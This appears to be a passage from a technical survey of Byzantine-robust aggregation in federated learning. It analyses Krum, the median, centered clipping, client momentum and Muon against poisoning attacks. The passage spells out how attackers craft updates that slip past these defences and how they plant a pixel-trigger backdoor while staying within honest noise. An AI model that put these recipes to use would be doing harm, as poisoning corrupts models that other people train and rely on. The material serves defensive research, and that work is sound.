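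With 24 attackers among 50 clients, s is 2 and (n − s)/n is 0.96, so z is 1.75. With fewer attackers, more honest clients must lie beyond them, so the attackers have to stay closer to the mean. For 12 attackers among 51 clients, s is 14 and the ratio is 37/51, or about 0.73, so z is only about 0.6. Even this is a little too high, because the 14 must come from the 39 honest clients. Using 25/39 as the ratio would give a z of about 0.36.

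Krum selects an update by its score rather than by a median. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, each score is the sum of squared distances to the 37 nearest neighbours. An attacker's squared distance from an honest update is (1 + z²)·dσ², which is 2dσ² at z = 1. Its neighbours are the 11 other attackers, whose identical updates are at distance zero, and 26 honest clients, so its score is 52dσ². All 37 of an honest client's neighbours are at 2dσ², which gives a score of 74dσ², so Krum selects an attacker by a wide margin.

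| z | Attacker's score, in dσ² | Honest client's score, in dσ² | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 35.4 | 66.3 | an attacker |
| 1.0 | 52.0 | 74.0 | an attacker |
| 1.5 | 84.5 | 74.0 | an honest client |

The attackers lose their advantage at about z = 1.36, the limit on L found above.

#### Accuracy under the attack

To measure the damage such shifts do, Baruch and colleagues first had every client shift every parameter, with plain averaging at the server. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% at z = 0.5 and to 20.9% at z = 1. Accuracy fell less on MNIST, from 96.1% to 89.0% at z = 0.5, 82.4% at z = 1 and 77.8% at z = 1.5. Honest noise of the same size does much less harm because it largely cancels out over many rounds.

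In a test on CIFAR10, attackers made up about a fifth of the clients and shifted their updates by one standard deviation, σ (z = 1). Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack reduced it, in relative terms, by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Krum's resulting accuracy of about 20% was almost exactly the accuracy when every client shifts by one σ, so Krum was apparently selecting an attacker in nearly every round. The order was the same on MNIST, with averaging best and Krum worst, when 12 of 51 clients were attackers and z = 1.5. On CIFAR10, attackers making up only 5% of clients cut Krum's accuracy by a third.

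Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients shift their updates by 1.5σ, the average moves by 0.36σ, but Krum's output moves by the full 1.5σ when it selects an attacker's update. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend averaging, because simpler attacks defeat it. They suggest that attackers unsure of the server's rule could use one client to attack averaging and the rest to attack a robust rule.

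The published comparison somewhat overstates how much the attack damages the robust rules, because its only unattacked baseline is plain averaging. In the 2017 experiments, Krum already did much worse than averaging when there were no attackers. Part of Krum's shortfall probably comes from using only one client's update, but the size of that part can't be determined without an unattacked run of each rule.

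#### The size of the shifts

The tests also used larger shifts than the formula allows. Baruch and colleagues justified 1.5 as a cautious reduction from 1.75, but the formula gives 1.75 for 24 attackers among 50 clients. It gives 0.6 for the 12 among 51 in the MNIST test, and about 0.5 for the 20% on CIFAR10. At 1.5σ only two or three of the 39 honest clients would lie further out, so the attackers' value could not have been the median. The attack still lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean, which the derivation doesn't explain. Krum's scores don't explain its MNIST result either, because they favour the honest clients at z = 1.5. Either real updates differed from the idealised assumptions in a way that helped the attackers, or Krum's own weakness caused more of the loss than the comparison suggests.

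Krum would probably still have failed on CIFAR10 if the attackers had kept to the formula. A smaller z gives them a larger margin in the scores, and once Krum selects an attacker, it uses that update unchanged. Its accuracy should then be close to the 28.4% that Baruch and colleagues measured when every client shifted by 0.5σ. On MNIST, the same reasoning gives about 89%, a much milder result than their figures suggest. Later attacks search for the largest deviation that the server's rule will accept instead of using such a formula.

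#### Backdoors

Attackers can also plant a backdoor within the same margin. They start from the estimated honest mean and train the model on examples that carry the wrong label they want it to predict. A second loss term penalises each parameter's distance from the mean, in units of z·σⱼ. Before sending the result, they clamp every parameter to within z·σⱼ of the mean. Baruch and colleagues used z = 0.2 for this, well inside the range their formula allows, so the mismatch over z doesn't affect these results.

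In one test, 12 of the 51 clients were attackers. Their trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image, which was meant to make the model output class 0.

| Rule | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR10 | Accuracy on clean images, MNIST | Accuracy on clean images, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
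| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |

The backdoor lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than one point, which an operator would hardly notice. On CIFAR10 it lowered accuracy under Krum by about seven points, and an operator who knew what accuracy to expect might well investigate. When the attackers planted a wrong label for a single training image, the model returned that label more than 95% of the time under every rule, including averaging. The square backdoor also worked against averaging on MNIST. With z = 1 and more weight on the backdoor, it succeeded 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 95.6%.

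#### The premise that fails

The attack can work while most of Krum's assumptions hold. The attackers can be few enough, the server can know their number, and honest data can be i.i.d., but the noise condition has to fail. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, the condition requires the true gradient to be more than 23.5 times as long as the typical honest error, √d·σ. A shift of one σ in every parameter is exactly √d·σ long, so it would change such a gradient by about 4%, too little to matter. In the MNIST test, clients used batches of 83 examples, which would have met the condition only if the noise of a single example were less than two fifths of the gradient's length. This is unlikely for most of training.

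A NeurIPS referee for *A Little Is Enough* (2019) summed up the paper's message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether that was a tautology. The meta-review called the attack strong and useful but asked for a clearer threat model, because some of the defenses might still be robust in their original setting. The published abstract states that the attack depends on a high enough variance between clients' gradients.

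The referee was right about the logic, but the paper still showed that Krum can do much worse than no defence when its noise condition fails, as it did on CIFAR10. This matters because ordinary batch sizes violate the condition, and a server operator has no easy way to check it during training. Krum had degraded gently against the crude attacks of 2017, so before 2019 one could suppose that it would generally do so outside its guarantee.

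### Close to the true gradient but pointing away from it

Shifting every parameter by z·σ ignores the direction of the true gradient g. An attacker who knows that direction can use the same margin within the noise to reverse the direction of the aggregation rule's output. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) calls this inner product manipulation. A small step lowers the loss only if the inner product of the output and g is positive. Many robust rules guarantee only that their output lies within some distance of g. If that distance is larger than ‖g‖, the output can meet the guarantee and still have a negative inner product with g.

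The attackers compute the mean of the honest updates and all send −ε times that mean, where ε is positive. For Krum, ε should be small. The malicious update then points opposite the honest mean but stays near zero, which is close to the honest updates when the gradient is small.

Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers each send −0.1. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and Krum picks the update with the lowest score. An attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers, at distance zero, and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the client that sent 0. Krum therefore returns −0.1, and the model takes a step that increases the loss.

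They also proved that the attack works in some cases with n = 2f + 3. An attacker's score then includes its distances to only two honest neighbours, however many clients there are, while an honest client's score grows with every client added. With enough clients, Krum must therefore select an attacker's update. The theorem requires more than 20 honest clients for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. It also assumes that no honest update is further from the honest mean than the mean is from zero.

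The experiments used far fewer clients. On CIFAR10, with 25 clients of whom 11 were Byzantine, the most that Krum allows, the attack started after training had made some progress. Krum failed at small values of ε and at ε = 1, but withstood the attack at ε = 10. The theorem covers none of these cases, because 14 honest clients are too few.

The limit on L explains the pattern better. The attackers' update lies (1 + ε)·‖g‖ from the honest mean, and with 11 attackers among 25 clients, L can be up to 3.3·√d·σ. So at ε = 0.1 the attack works once the gradient is shorter than about three times the typical honest error. At ε = 10 it works only once the gradient is shorter than about 0.3 times that error, which happens much later in training, if at all. The strong attack in the 2017 experiments reversed the gradient and scaled it up, which amounts to a large ε, and Krum withstood it because the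 scaling put the update too far from the honest mean.

The coordinate-wise median has a different weakness. If three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. The attackers' values only need to be lower than every honest value, by any amount. In the experiments, with 12 of 25 clients Byzantine, the median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, so attackers who don't know which of the two rules the server uses can choose a small ε and defeat both. Plain averaging would have worked with a small ε, because with 14 honest clients and 11 attackers at ε = 0.1, the average is about half the honest mean and points in the same direction.

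Xie and colleagues proposed a revised definition of Byzantine tolerance that requires the expected output to have a non-negative inner product with the true gradient. They wrote that their attacks succeed even when the earlier papers' assumptions hold. This can't be right for Krum, because Krum's proposition guarantees (α, f)-Byzantine resilience wherever the noise condition holds. The first condition of that resilience requires a positive inner product, which also satisfies the new definition.

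The noise condition is therefore again the premise that fails, as Xie and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper. It fails as training nears convergence, so Krum becomes more exposed as training succeeds. The condition seems much stricter than is needed to stop this attack. With 11 attackers among 25 clients, η is about 58.6, but in the idealised calculation the attack fails once the gradient is longer than about three typical errors. Between the two figures, Krum has no guarantee but may still be safe from this attack. Honest clients can also reduce the noise by averaging their gradients over many rounds, which led to momentum being proposed as a defence.

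### Fewer parameters at a time

The distance a harmful update can deviate while staying within honest noise grows with √d, so another defense is to use vectors with fewer dimensions. In Chang and colleagues' system, Cronus, each client trains its own model and, instead of updates, sends the server its predictions on a shared set of unlabelled public examples. For a task with ten classes, the server combines the clients' ten-dimensional vectors separately for each example, so √d is about 3. The robust average of these vectors becomes the example's label, and the clients train on those labels together with their own data.

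In the Cronus paper's tests, no attack, including *A Little Is Enough*, lowered Cronus's accuracy by more than about two points, while Krum and Bulyan were both susceptible to that attack. But none of these attacks was designed specifically to defeat Cronus. Cronus also needs public data, and without an attack it reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 88.4% for FedAvg and 66.8% for clients training alone.

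A milder change keeps the updates and splits them by layer. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) run Krum separately on each layer and join the selected layers, which may come from different clients, into one update. In one of their networks, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer about 600, so ordinary Krum in effect chooses a client by its dense layer and takes the rest of that client's update with it.

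García-Márquez and colleagues also replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two updates. Cosine distance ignores length, so an attacker could send an enormous update in a plausible direction. To prevent this, the server first shortens every update longer than the median length. They argue that, after this step, cosine and Euclidean distance rank updates in the same order. That would be exactly true if all updates had equal length, but the step leaves the shorter half unchanged.

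Their theoretical argument for splitting by layer is that Krum's bound on sin α grows with √d, so smaller pieces should give a smaller angle. A layer does have less noise than the whole update, but it also has a smaller gradient, and the bound depends on the ratio of the two. Their proof uses the worst layer's ratio, which is never smaller than the ratio for the whole update. Adding up the layers' inner products instead gives a bound at least as good as ordinary Krum's, but any gain comes from noise that is uneven across layers, not from the lower dimension.

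Splitting by layer would only partly help against the attacks in this section. It would limit a single attacker's one-parameter shift to about 24σ in a layer of 600 parameters, but would still allow about 1,265σ in the dense layer. It would not stop small shifts in every parameter, because both scores, 52dσ² and 74dσ², shrink in proportion to the layer's size, so the attackers would win in each layer as they did with the full update. Using cosine distance would leave the attackers another advantage, since the angle between identical copies is zero.

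García-Márquez and colleagues used label flipping, in which Byzantine clients train on randomly relabelled examples, rather than any of these attacks. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten rounds for ordinary Krum and for Krum with both changes.

| Dataset | Krum, no attack | Both changes, no attack | Krum, label flipping | Both changes, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
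| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2% | 87.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| EMNIST digits, shuffled | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| EMNIST digits, one writer per client | 89.9% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA smiles, shuffled | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| CelebA smiles, one person per client | 72.4% | 88.5% | 72.3% | 88.7% |

The changes helped on every dataset. The largest gain was 16 points, on photographs of celebrities with one person per client, and it was equally large with and without attackers. Most of that gain came from cosine distance and the shortening step, which together reached 87.0% without the split by layer, while the split alone reached 71.2%. The same two steps most helped a rule that García-Márquez and colleagues call Bulyan, raising its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 94.6% with no attack. That rule averages the five updates with the best Krum scores, so it is Multi-Krum with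 m = 5.

Label flipping reduced ordinary Krum's accuracy by less than one point on every dataset, so the experiments leave almost no room to show an improvement in robustness. They do show that Krum loses accuracy among honest clients because of how it measures distance, and that the loss is largest when the clients' data differ.

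## Momentum and attacks spread over many rounds

Krum's guarantee holds only when honest gradients have little noise, and the attacks of 2019 work when the noise is high. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) identify the low-noise requirement as the main weakness of existing defences. They propose that each client send an average of its own gradients over many rounds.

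### How strict the noise condition is

Krum's noise condition becomes much stricter as the number of attackers approaches the permitted limit. With 51 clients, the factor η rises from 23.5 for 12 attackers to about 177 for 24, the limit. At that limit, batches of 83 examples, the size Baruch and colleagues used on MNIST, would meet the condition only if the noise of a single example were no more than about a twentieth of the gradient's length.

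The noise condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum can still choose well when the condition isn't met. But according to *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), nobody had found a necessary condition, so the noise condition was the only theoretical test of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience.

### What a server without memory cannot do

Attacks that hide in the variation among honest updates do damage by pushing the model in a similar direction round after round. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed this for *A Little Is Enough*, an attack that shifts every parameter by a fraction of the honest standard deviation. The shifts in consecutive rounds pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.94. When the attackers reversed the sign of the shift every other round but kept its size the same, training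 under the trimmed mean converged normally.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server that looks at each round separately cannot fully stop such attackers. Their theorem has four premises:

- The server's result does not depend on which client sent which gradient. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all fit this description.
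- Honest gradients are i.i.d. and correct on average, with variance σ².
- A share δ = f/n of the clients is Byzantine. These clients see everything and stay the same throughout training.
- f is at least 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds.

For any such server, there is a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ whose expected value after t rounds exceeds its minimum by at least the order of δσ²/μ.

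The proof constructs two training jobs that the server cannot tell apart. Take one parameter w and 51 clients.

1. In the first job every client is honest. A client's gradient is usually μw, but with probability δ/6 it is far lower. For δ = 12/51 that probability is about 0.039 and the rare value is μw − 5.05σ. The average gradient is μw − 0.198σ, so the loss is lowest at w = 0.198σ/μ.
2. In the second job every honest gradient is exactly μw, so the loss is lowest at w = 0. Twelve clients are Byzantine. Each round they work out at random how many clients would have drawn the rare value in the first job, about two on average, and that many of them send it.
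3. The server receives the same mix of numbers in both jobs. If it ignores the rare values it gets the first job wrong, and if it heeds them it gets the second wrong.

The imitation fails only if more than 12 clients would have drawn the rare value in one round, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million. A server that kept records of earlier rounds could easily tell the jobs apart, because the rare values come from all 51 clients in turn in the first job and always from the same 12 in the second.

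The premise about f is stricter than necessary because it comes from a loose bound on the chance that the imitation fails. Taken literally, 12 attackers are enough for only 7 rounds, and 10,000 rounds need at least 41 attackers. Given the figure of one in ten million, however, 12 attackers could keep up the imitation for many thousands of rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues sometimes describe the outcome as divergence, but for a fixed loss their theorem proves only that some error always remains, and clients can reduce that error by using larger batches. The theorem also relies on a loss and a noise distribution constructed for the proof, so a server without memory may do well on other problems.

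The assumption that the same clients are malicious in every round matters more in practice. If attackers could control a different set of clients each round, the bound would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which is easy when the participants are ten banks. In a cross-device system, each phone probably takes part only once, so the server has no history of its updates to use.

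### Momentum at the clients

The server does not have to keep the history itself. With client momentum, each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that average:

m_new = (1 − β)·g + β·m_old

Here g is the client's latest gradient and β is the momentum coefficient, which lies between 0 and 1. The server applies its aggregation rule to these averages as it would to gradients.

A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. If the noise in different rounds is independent, the variance of the average is

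(1 − β)²·(1 + β² + β⁴ + …)·σ² = σ²·(1 − β)/(1 + β)

| β | Variance compared with one gradient | Typical noise compared with one gradient | Average age of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/19 | 23% | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | 1/199 | 7% | 99 rounds |

With β = 0.9, a client that uses batches of 83 examples gets the noise level of a batch of 1,577 without computing any extra gradients.

A steady shift by the attackers does not average out, so it becomes easier to detect as the noise around it shrinks. In the idealised calculation for 12 attackers among 51 clients, Krum selects an attacker's update for shifts of up to 1.36 standard deviations. With momentum, attackers can still stay within that limit, but only if they shift each parameter by no more than 0.31 of the original standard deviation at β = 0.9, or 0.10 at β = 0.99.

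Momentum has to be applied before aggregation. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues, points out that with plain averaging it makes no difference whether the clients or the server apply momentum, because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. The order matters with Krum, because if the server applies momentum to Krum's output, Krum has already chosen among noisy gradients, and averaging its choices preserves any consistent bias in them.

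El Mhamdi and colleagues tested client momentum in 736 training configurations, with two attacks and six defences, and ran each configuration five times. Client momentum raised accuracy in every case where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%. It recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases, and less in the rest.

Their abstract says the method increases the variance, which seems to contradict the table because the two scale momentum differently. The abstract's version omits the factor (1 − β), so it adds gradients up instead of averaging them. At β = 0.9, a steady gradient then grows tenfold and the noise grows 2.3-fold, so the ratio of noise to gradient falls by a factor of 4.4, the same as with averaging.

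Even that reduction may not satisfy Krum's original condition. With 12 attackers among 51 clients and β = 0.9, the gradient would still have to be 5.4 times as long as the noise in a single client's gradient. With β = 0.99, it would have to be 1.7 times as long.

#### The cost of old gradients

The gradients in the average were computed on earlier versions of the model. Suppose the parameters move by at most s per round and the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of movement. The expected value of the momentum can then differ from the current true gradient by up to 9Ls at β = 0.9 and 99Ls at β = 0.99. To keep this error small, the server must take smaller steps. The convergence proof by Karimireddy and colleagues sets 1 − β = 8Lη, where η is the step size, so raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 divides η by ten.

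Momentum can also raise the ratio of noise to gradient. If training overshoots back and forth across a valley, successive gradients point in opposite directions and cancel in the average. At β = 0.9, the ratio rises once the averaged gradient is less than 23% as long as the current one.

One remedy is to correct the old average for the movement of the parameters. With this correction, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient falls as T^(−2/3) over T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for ordinary momentum. Another variant, in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026), applies momentum twice and has clients send compressed updates. At β = 0.9, the second averaging lowers the variance to about 1/38 that of a single gradient but doubles the average age to 18 rounds. Ordinary momentum with the same average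 age would reach 1/37, so averaging twice has almost no advantage in reducing noise. It does smooth the changes from round to round, since a new gradient enters with a weight of 1% instead of 10%.

#### What the convergence proof requires

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that client momentum works with any aggregation rule whose expected squared distance from the honest average is at most c·δ·ρ². Here c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The average squared gradient over T rounds is then of the order of

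√( (σ²/T)·(1/n + δ) )

This goes to zero as T grows, so the permanent error of the memoryless rules disappears. Because δ = f/n, f attackers multiply the number of rounds needed by 1 + f, ignoring constants. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, for example, training takes 13 times as many rounds.

Krum does not meet the requirement, because the rule must return the exact average of the updates when δ is zero, and Krum returns one of the updates instead. Karimireddy and colleagues give examples where this matters even with no attackers and i.i.d. data. If honest gradients are +1 or −1 with equal odds, the true gradient is 0, but Krum always returns +1 or −1. In a more realistic test, they made each digit in MNIST half as common as the one before, shuffled the data among 16 clients and used batches of one example. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the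 smallest total distance to all updates) reached only 75% accuracy, which is the two most common digits' share of the data. Gradients from rare digits lay far from the rest, so the rules treated them as outliers. Batches of one are an extreme choice, and Karimireddy and colleagues accept that these rules may suffice for ordinary image recognition with large batches.

### Centered clipping

To meet the requirement, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centered clipping, which shortens suspicious updates instead of discarding them. The server starts from a reference point v, normally its own output from the previous round, and computes

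v_new = v + (1/n)·Σ (uᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖)

The server leaves an update unchanged if it is within distance τ of the reference. It pulls any other update back to distance τ, so one attacker can move the output by at most τ/n. A single pass per round is usually enough, and its computation time grows in proportion to n, while Krum's grows with n².

The five honest values are again 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, and their average is 1.22. With v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the output is 1.29 if two attackers both send 9, and 1.00 if they both send −1,000.

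The proof covers at most 10% Byzantine clients, which means one bank in ten or five clients in 51. After l passes, the expected squared distance from the honest average is at most

3·(9.7δ)ˡ·(the expected squared distance at the start) + 4000·δρ²

At δ = 0.1, each pass removes only 3% of the first term, and the second term is 400ρ². The guarantee therefore allows an error 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates, which is worse than picking an honest client at random. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. Momentum shrinks ρ as training runs get longer, so even a large constant does not prevent eventual convergence.

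Choosing the radius τ is a more practical difficulty. In the proof, τ is of the order of ρ/√δ, up to logarithmic factors, where ρ measures how widely honest updates spread and δ is the share of Byzantine clients, so the server needs to know both. Karimireddy and colleagues tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum and found that accuracy was stable. Özfatura and colleagues found that centered clipping was more prone to diverge at radii of 10 and above. With momentum of β = 0.99 and clients whose data differed, a radius of 0.1 failed even when every client was honest.

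In the original experiments, 25 clients trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with batches of 32. Five clients were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 were under inner product manipulation, the attack that reverses the direction of the output. Momentum generally helped every rule, including Krum. Centered clipping with momentum did best almost throughout, and under the two attacks of 2019 it came very close to the accuracy reached without an attack. Since 20% and 44% of clients were attackers, well above the 10% in the proof, the results are evidence about those particular attacks but don't test the guarantee.

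### An attack on the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues argued that centered clipping did well because existing attacks aimed at the wrong place. Those attacks start from the current honest average, but the server measures distance from its previous output. An attacker can calculate that output from the last change in the model and the step size, then build the attack around it:

1. The attackers choose a target direction, made up of nine parts previous output and one part current honest average.
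2. They take a fixed vector and remove the part of it that lies along the target. The remainder is at right angles to the target, and they scale it to length 1.
3. They add it to the previous output and send the result.

If the clipping radius τ is 1, the malicious update lies exactly at the radius, so the server accepts it unchanged. If τ is 0.1, the server shortens the added vector but doesn't change its direction, because clipping limits only length. The poisoned output then becomes the next reference point. Momentum helps the attackers because it makes the target's direction change slowly, which keeps their push pointing the same way from round to round.

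An angle check against the previous output would not have caught the malicious updates. With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, they had an average cosine of 0.77 with the previous output, while the honest average had only 0.2, so the honest clients looked like the outliers.

The tests had five attackers among 25 clients. With shuffled data and β = 0.99, the attack cut centered clipping's accuracy by 5 to 7% on Fashion-MNIST, nearly 35% on CIFAR10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. Karimireddy and colleagues had recommended this high momentum coefficient for CIFAR10. The share of attackers was 20%, twice the 10% limit in their theorem, so the attack does not refute the theorem, but it does undo the experimental case for centered clipping above that limit. The attack also needs little information, since the attackers barely use the average of the honest updates and never use their variance.

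#### Hiding the reference

The repair that Özfatura and colleagues offer, sequential centered clipping, makes the reference point hard to predict:

1. The server sorts clients by the cosine between their updates and the previous output, and splits the sorted list into clusters.
2. It draws one client at random from each cluster to form a small group, and repeats this until every client is in a group.
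3. It averages the first group, clips that average around the previous output and takes the result as the new reference. It then does the same with the next group, and so on.

With 25 clients in groups of three, the reference moves nine times in a round, and attackers do not know which reference their updates will be compared with. Sorting by angle is meant to put similar malicious updates into one cluster, so that each group contains at most one of them. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well against *A Little Is Enough*, whose updates can end up in several clusters. They recommend β = 0.9 to keep honest updates close together, and with that setting accuracy on CIFAR10 stayed near its level without attackers.

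They describe the defence as completely robust to their own attack, but none of the attacks they tried was designed against the new rule. Such an attack might exploit at least one feature of the rule. When a group's average lies within τ of the reference, it replaces the reference entirely, so the last group of three clients can determine the result of the whole round. An attacker's update in that group would have a weight of one third, compared with 1/25 under ordinary centered clipping.

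### A proof that covers a version of Krum

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues took a different route in their 2022 paper on resilient averaging of momentums. They looked for a criterion loose enough for existing rules to meet, and let momentum do the rest. A rule F is a resilient averaging rule with constant λ if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F − (average of S)‖ ≤ λ·(largest distance between two members of S)

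The inequality contains no true gradient, no probabilities and no noise condition. It has to hold for every group because the server cannot identify the honest clients.

Krum\*, the version of Krum that counts n − f − 1 neighbours, meets this criterion. To see why, let S be the set of honest clients and D the largest distance between any two of them.

1. An honest client has n − f − 1 honest peers within distance D, so its score is at most (n − f − 1)·D². The winner's score is no higher.
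2. A Byzantine winner has at least n − 2f honest clients among its neighbours. The nearest of them is therefore at a distance of at most D·√((n − f − 1)/(n − 2f)).
3. That honest client is within D of the honest average. So λ = 1 + √((n − f − 1)/(n − 2f)) is large enough, and an honest winner is within D anyway.

For 12 attackers among 51 clients, λ is about 2.2, and for 11 among 25 it is about 3.1. By itself this guarantee is weak, because D can be much larger than the gradient. Client momentum makes D small. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that with a suitable momentum coefficient and step size, the gradient goes to zero over a long training run for any resilient averaging rule, provided the loss is smooth and honest gradients are i.i.d. with bounded variance. The median and the trimmed mean are also resilient averaging rules.

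This is probably the best response to the failure of the noise condition. It works against almost any minority of attackers, while the proof for centered clipping only covers attackers who make up at most a tenth of clients, and it doesn't require the server to know the variance of honest updates. But it still assumes that honest clients draw their data from one distribution. Momentum can't help when that assumption fails, because averaging over time removes noise that changes from round to round, but a client with unusual data differs from the others in the same way every round.

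### Robust aggregation with the Muon optimiser

Recent work applies the same design to newer optimisers. Muon, which has improved the training of large language models, treats the momentum of each layer as a matrix and orthogonalises it before taking a step. Orthogonalising keeps the directions in which the matrix acts but sets all their strengths (its singular values) to 1. In practice, a few rounds of matrix multiplication approximate this.

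In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), each client sends its momentum, and the server applies a robust aggregation rule and then orthogonalises the output. The length of the step stays fixed however large a malicious update is, so attackers can influence only its direction. But orthogonalisation also strengthens weak directions. If the honest momentum of a layer were a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, an attacker who changed the 0 to 0.01 would get a step with both diagonal entries equal to 1. Real momentum has some noise in every direction, which would dilute this effect.

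Malinovsky and colleagues do not assume i.i.d. data. They prove that the average gradient falls to a floor that depends on how much honest clients differ, in line with known impossibility results. The server must know an upper limit, below one half, on the share of attackers, and its aggregation rule must work without knowing the spread of honest updates, which centered clipping does not. Krum can provide a related Euclidean guarantee if the server first averages client updates in small groups and runs Krum on the averages, subject to limits on the share of attackers and the group size.

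Converting a Euclidean guarantee to the norm that suits Muon weakens it by a factor that grows with the size of the layers, up to √512 (about 23) for a single 512-by-512 layer. The proof also covers approximate orthogonalisation, but only if the error stays below a set limit, which the five iterations used in the experiments do not ensure by themselves.

Malinovsky and colleagues simulated attacks while training two image classifiers on CIFAR10 and a language model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used five attacks on CIFAR10 and four on TinyStories, and ran each comparison five times. Under attack, robust Muon did better than the versions of ordinary and normalised gradient descent they tested. This may be partly because Muon is a better optimiser even without attacks. To separate this advantage from robustness to attacks, they compared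 Muon with a method that only normalises the length of each layer's step, starting both from the same partly trained models. Muon still reached higher accuracy under attack.

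## Attacks computed against a known rule

In the 2019 attacks, the attacker set the size of the shift by a formula or by hand. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can instead run it privately on candidate updates and send the most harmful one that the rule would accept.

Computing the best update against Krum breaks no premise of its guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues assumed attackers who know the rule and see every honest update, and their proof covers rounds in which Krum selects a Byzantine update, as it did in the example with seven clients. Such attacks do discredit the common practice of testing against attackers who send random vectors or train on flipped labels without accounting for the defence. Khan and colleagues found simple attacks of this kind in 40% of the defence papers they surveyed.

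### The largest step that Krum accepts

Fang and colleagues wrote the attackers' task in each round as an optimisation problem. Let F be the server's output if every client were honest and F′ its output under attack. Let sⱼ be +1 if parameter j would have increased without the attack and −1 if it would have decreased. The attackers choose their f updates to maximise

Σⱼ sⱼ·(Fⱼ − F′ⱼ)

In every round, the attackers push each parameter as far as they can against the direction in which honest training would have moved it.

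An exact solution is infeasible, because the attackers control f vectors of d parameters each and Krum's output changes abruptly whenever it selects a different client's update. Fang and colleagues made two simplifications that leave only a single number, λ, to choose. The main malicious update is −λ·s, which moves every parameter by the same amount λ in the wrong direction. The other f − 1 attackers send updates within a distance ε = 0.01 of it, since exact copies would be easy to spot.

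Only n − 2f − 1 honest clients then add to the main update's score, as in the earlier calculation with identical copies. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, that is 59 of its 78 neighbours.

This gives an upper limit on λ:

1. Let S be the lowest score among honest clients, counting only distances to other honest clients. Krum selects the malicious update only if its score is at most S.
2. That score is a sum over n − 2f − 1 honest clients, so at least one of them lies within √(S/(n − 2f − 1)) of the malicious update.
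3. The malicious update has length λ·√d. If the longest honest update has length R, every honest update is at least λ·√d − R away.

Hence

λ ≤ ( √(S/(n − 2f − 1)) + R ) / √d

The attackers set λ to this limit and run Krum. If Krum does not select the malicious update, they halve λ and try again, and they give up once λ falls below 0.00001.

Halving is a coarse search. Suppose honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation σ in each parameter and the true gradient is small enough to ignore. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the limit is about 2.63σ, and Krum would accept at most 1.28σ. The first halving gives 1.31σ, which is slightly too large, so the attackers halve again and use 0.66σ, about half the maximum Krum would accept.

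The same calculation shows that Krum rejects every update of the form −λ·s once the true gradient is longer than about 1.28 times the typical honest error. Such an update points away from the honest mean, so its distance from that mean is greater than the length of the gradient. The noise condition in Krum's guarantee requires a gradient more than 36 times as long as the typical error, so the attack works only when the gradient is far too short for the guarantee to apply.

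Attackers who can't see the other clients' updates compute honest updates on their own f clients and average them to estimate s. They also use these updates in place of the other clients' updates when searching for a λ at which Krum would select the malicious update. If they find none, they keep adding copies of the malicious update and searching again until they do.

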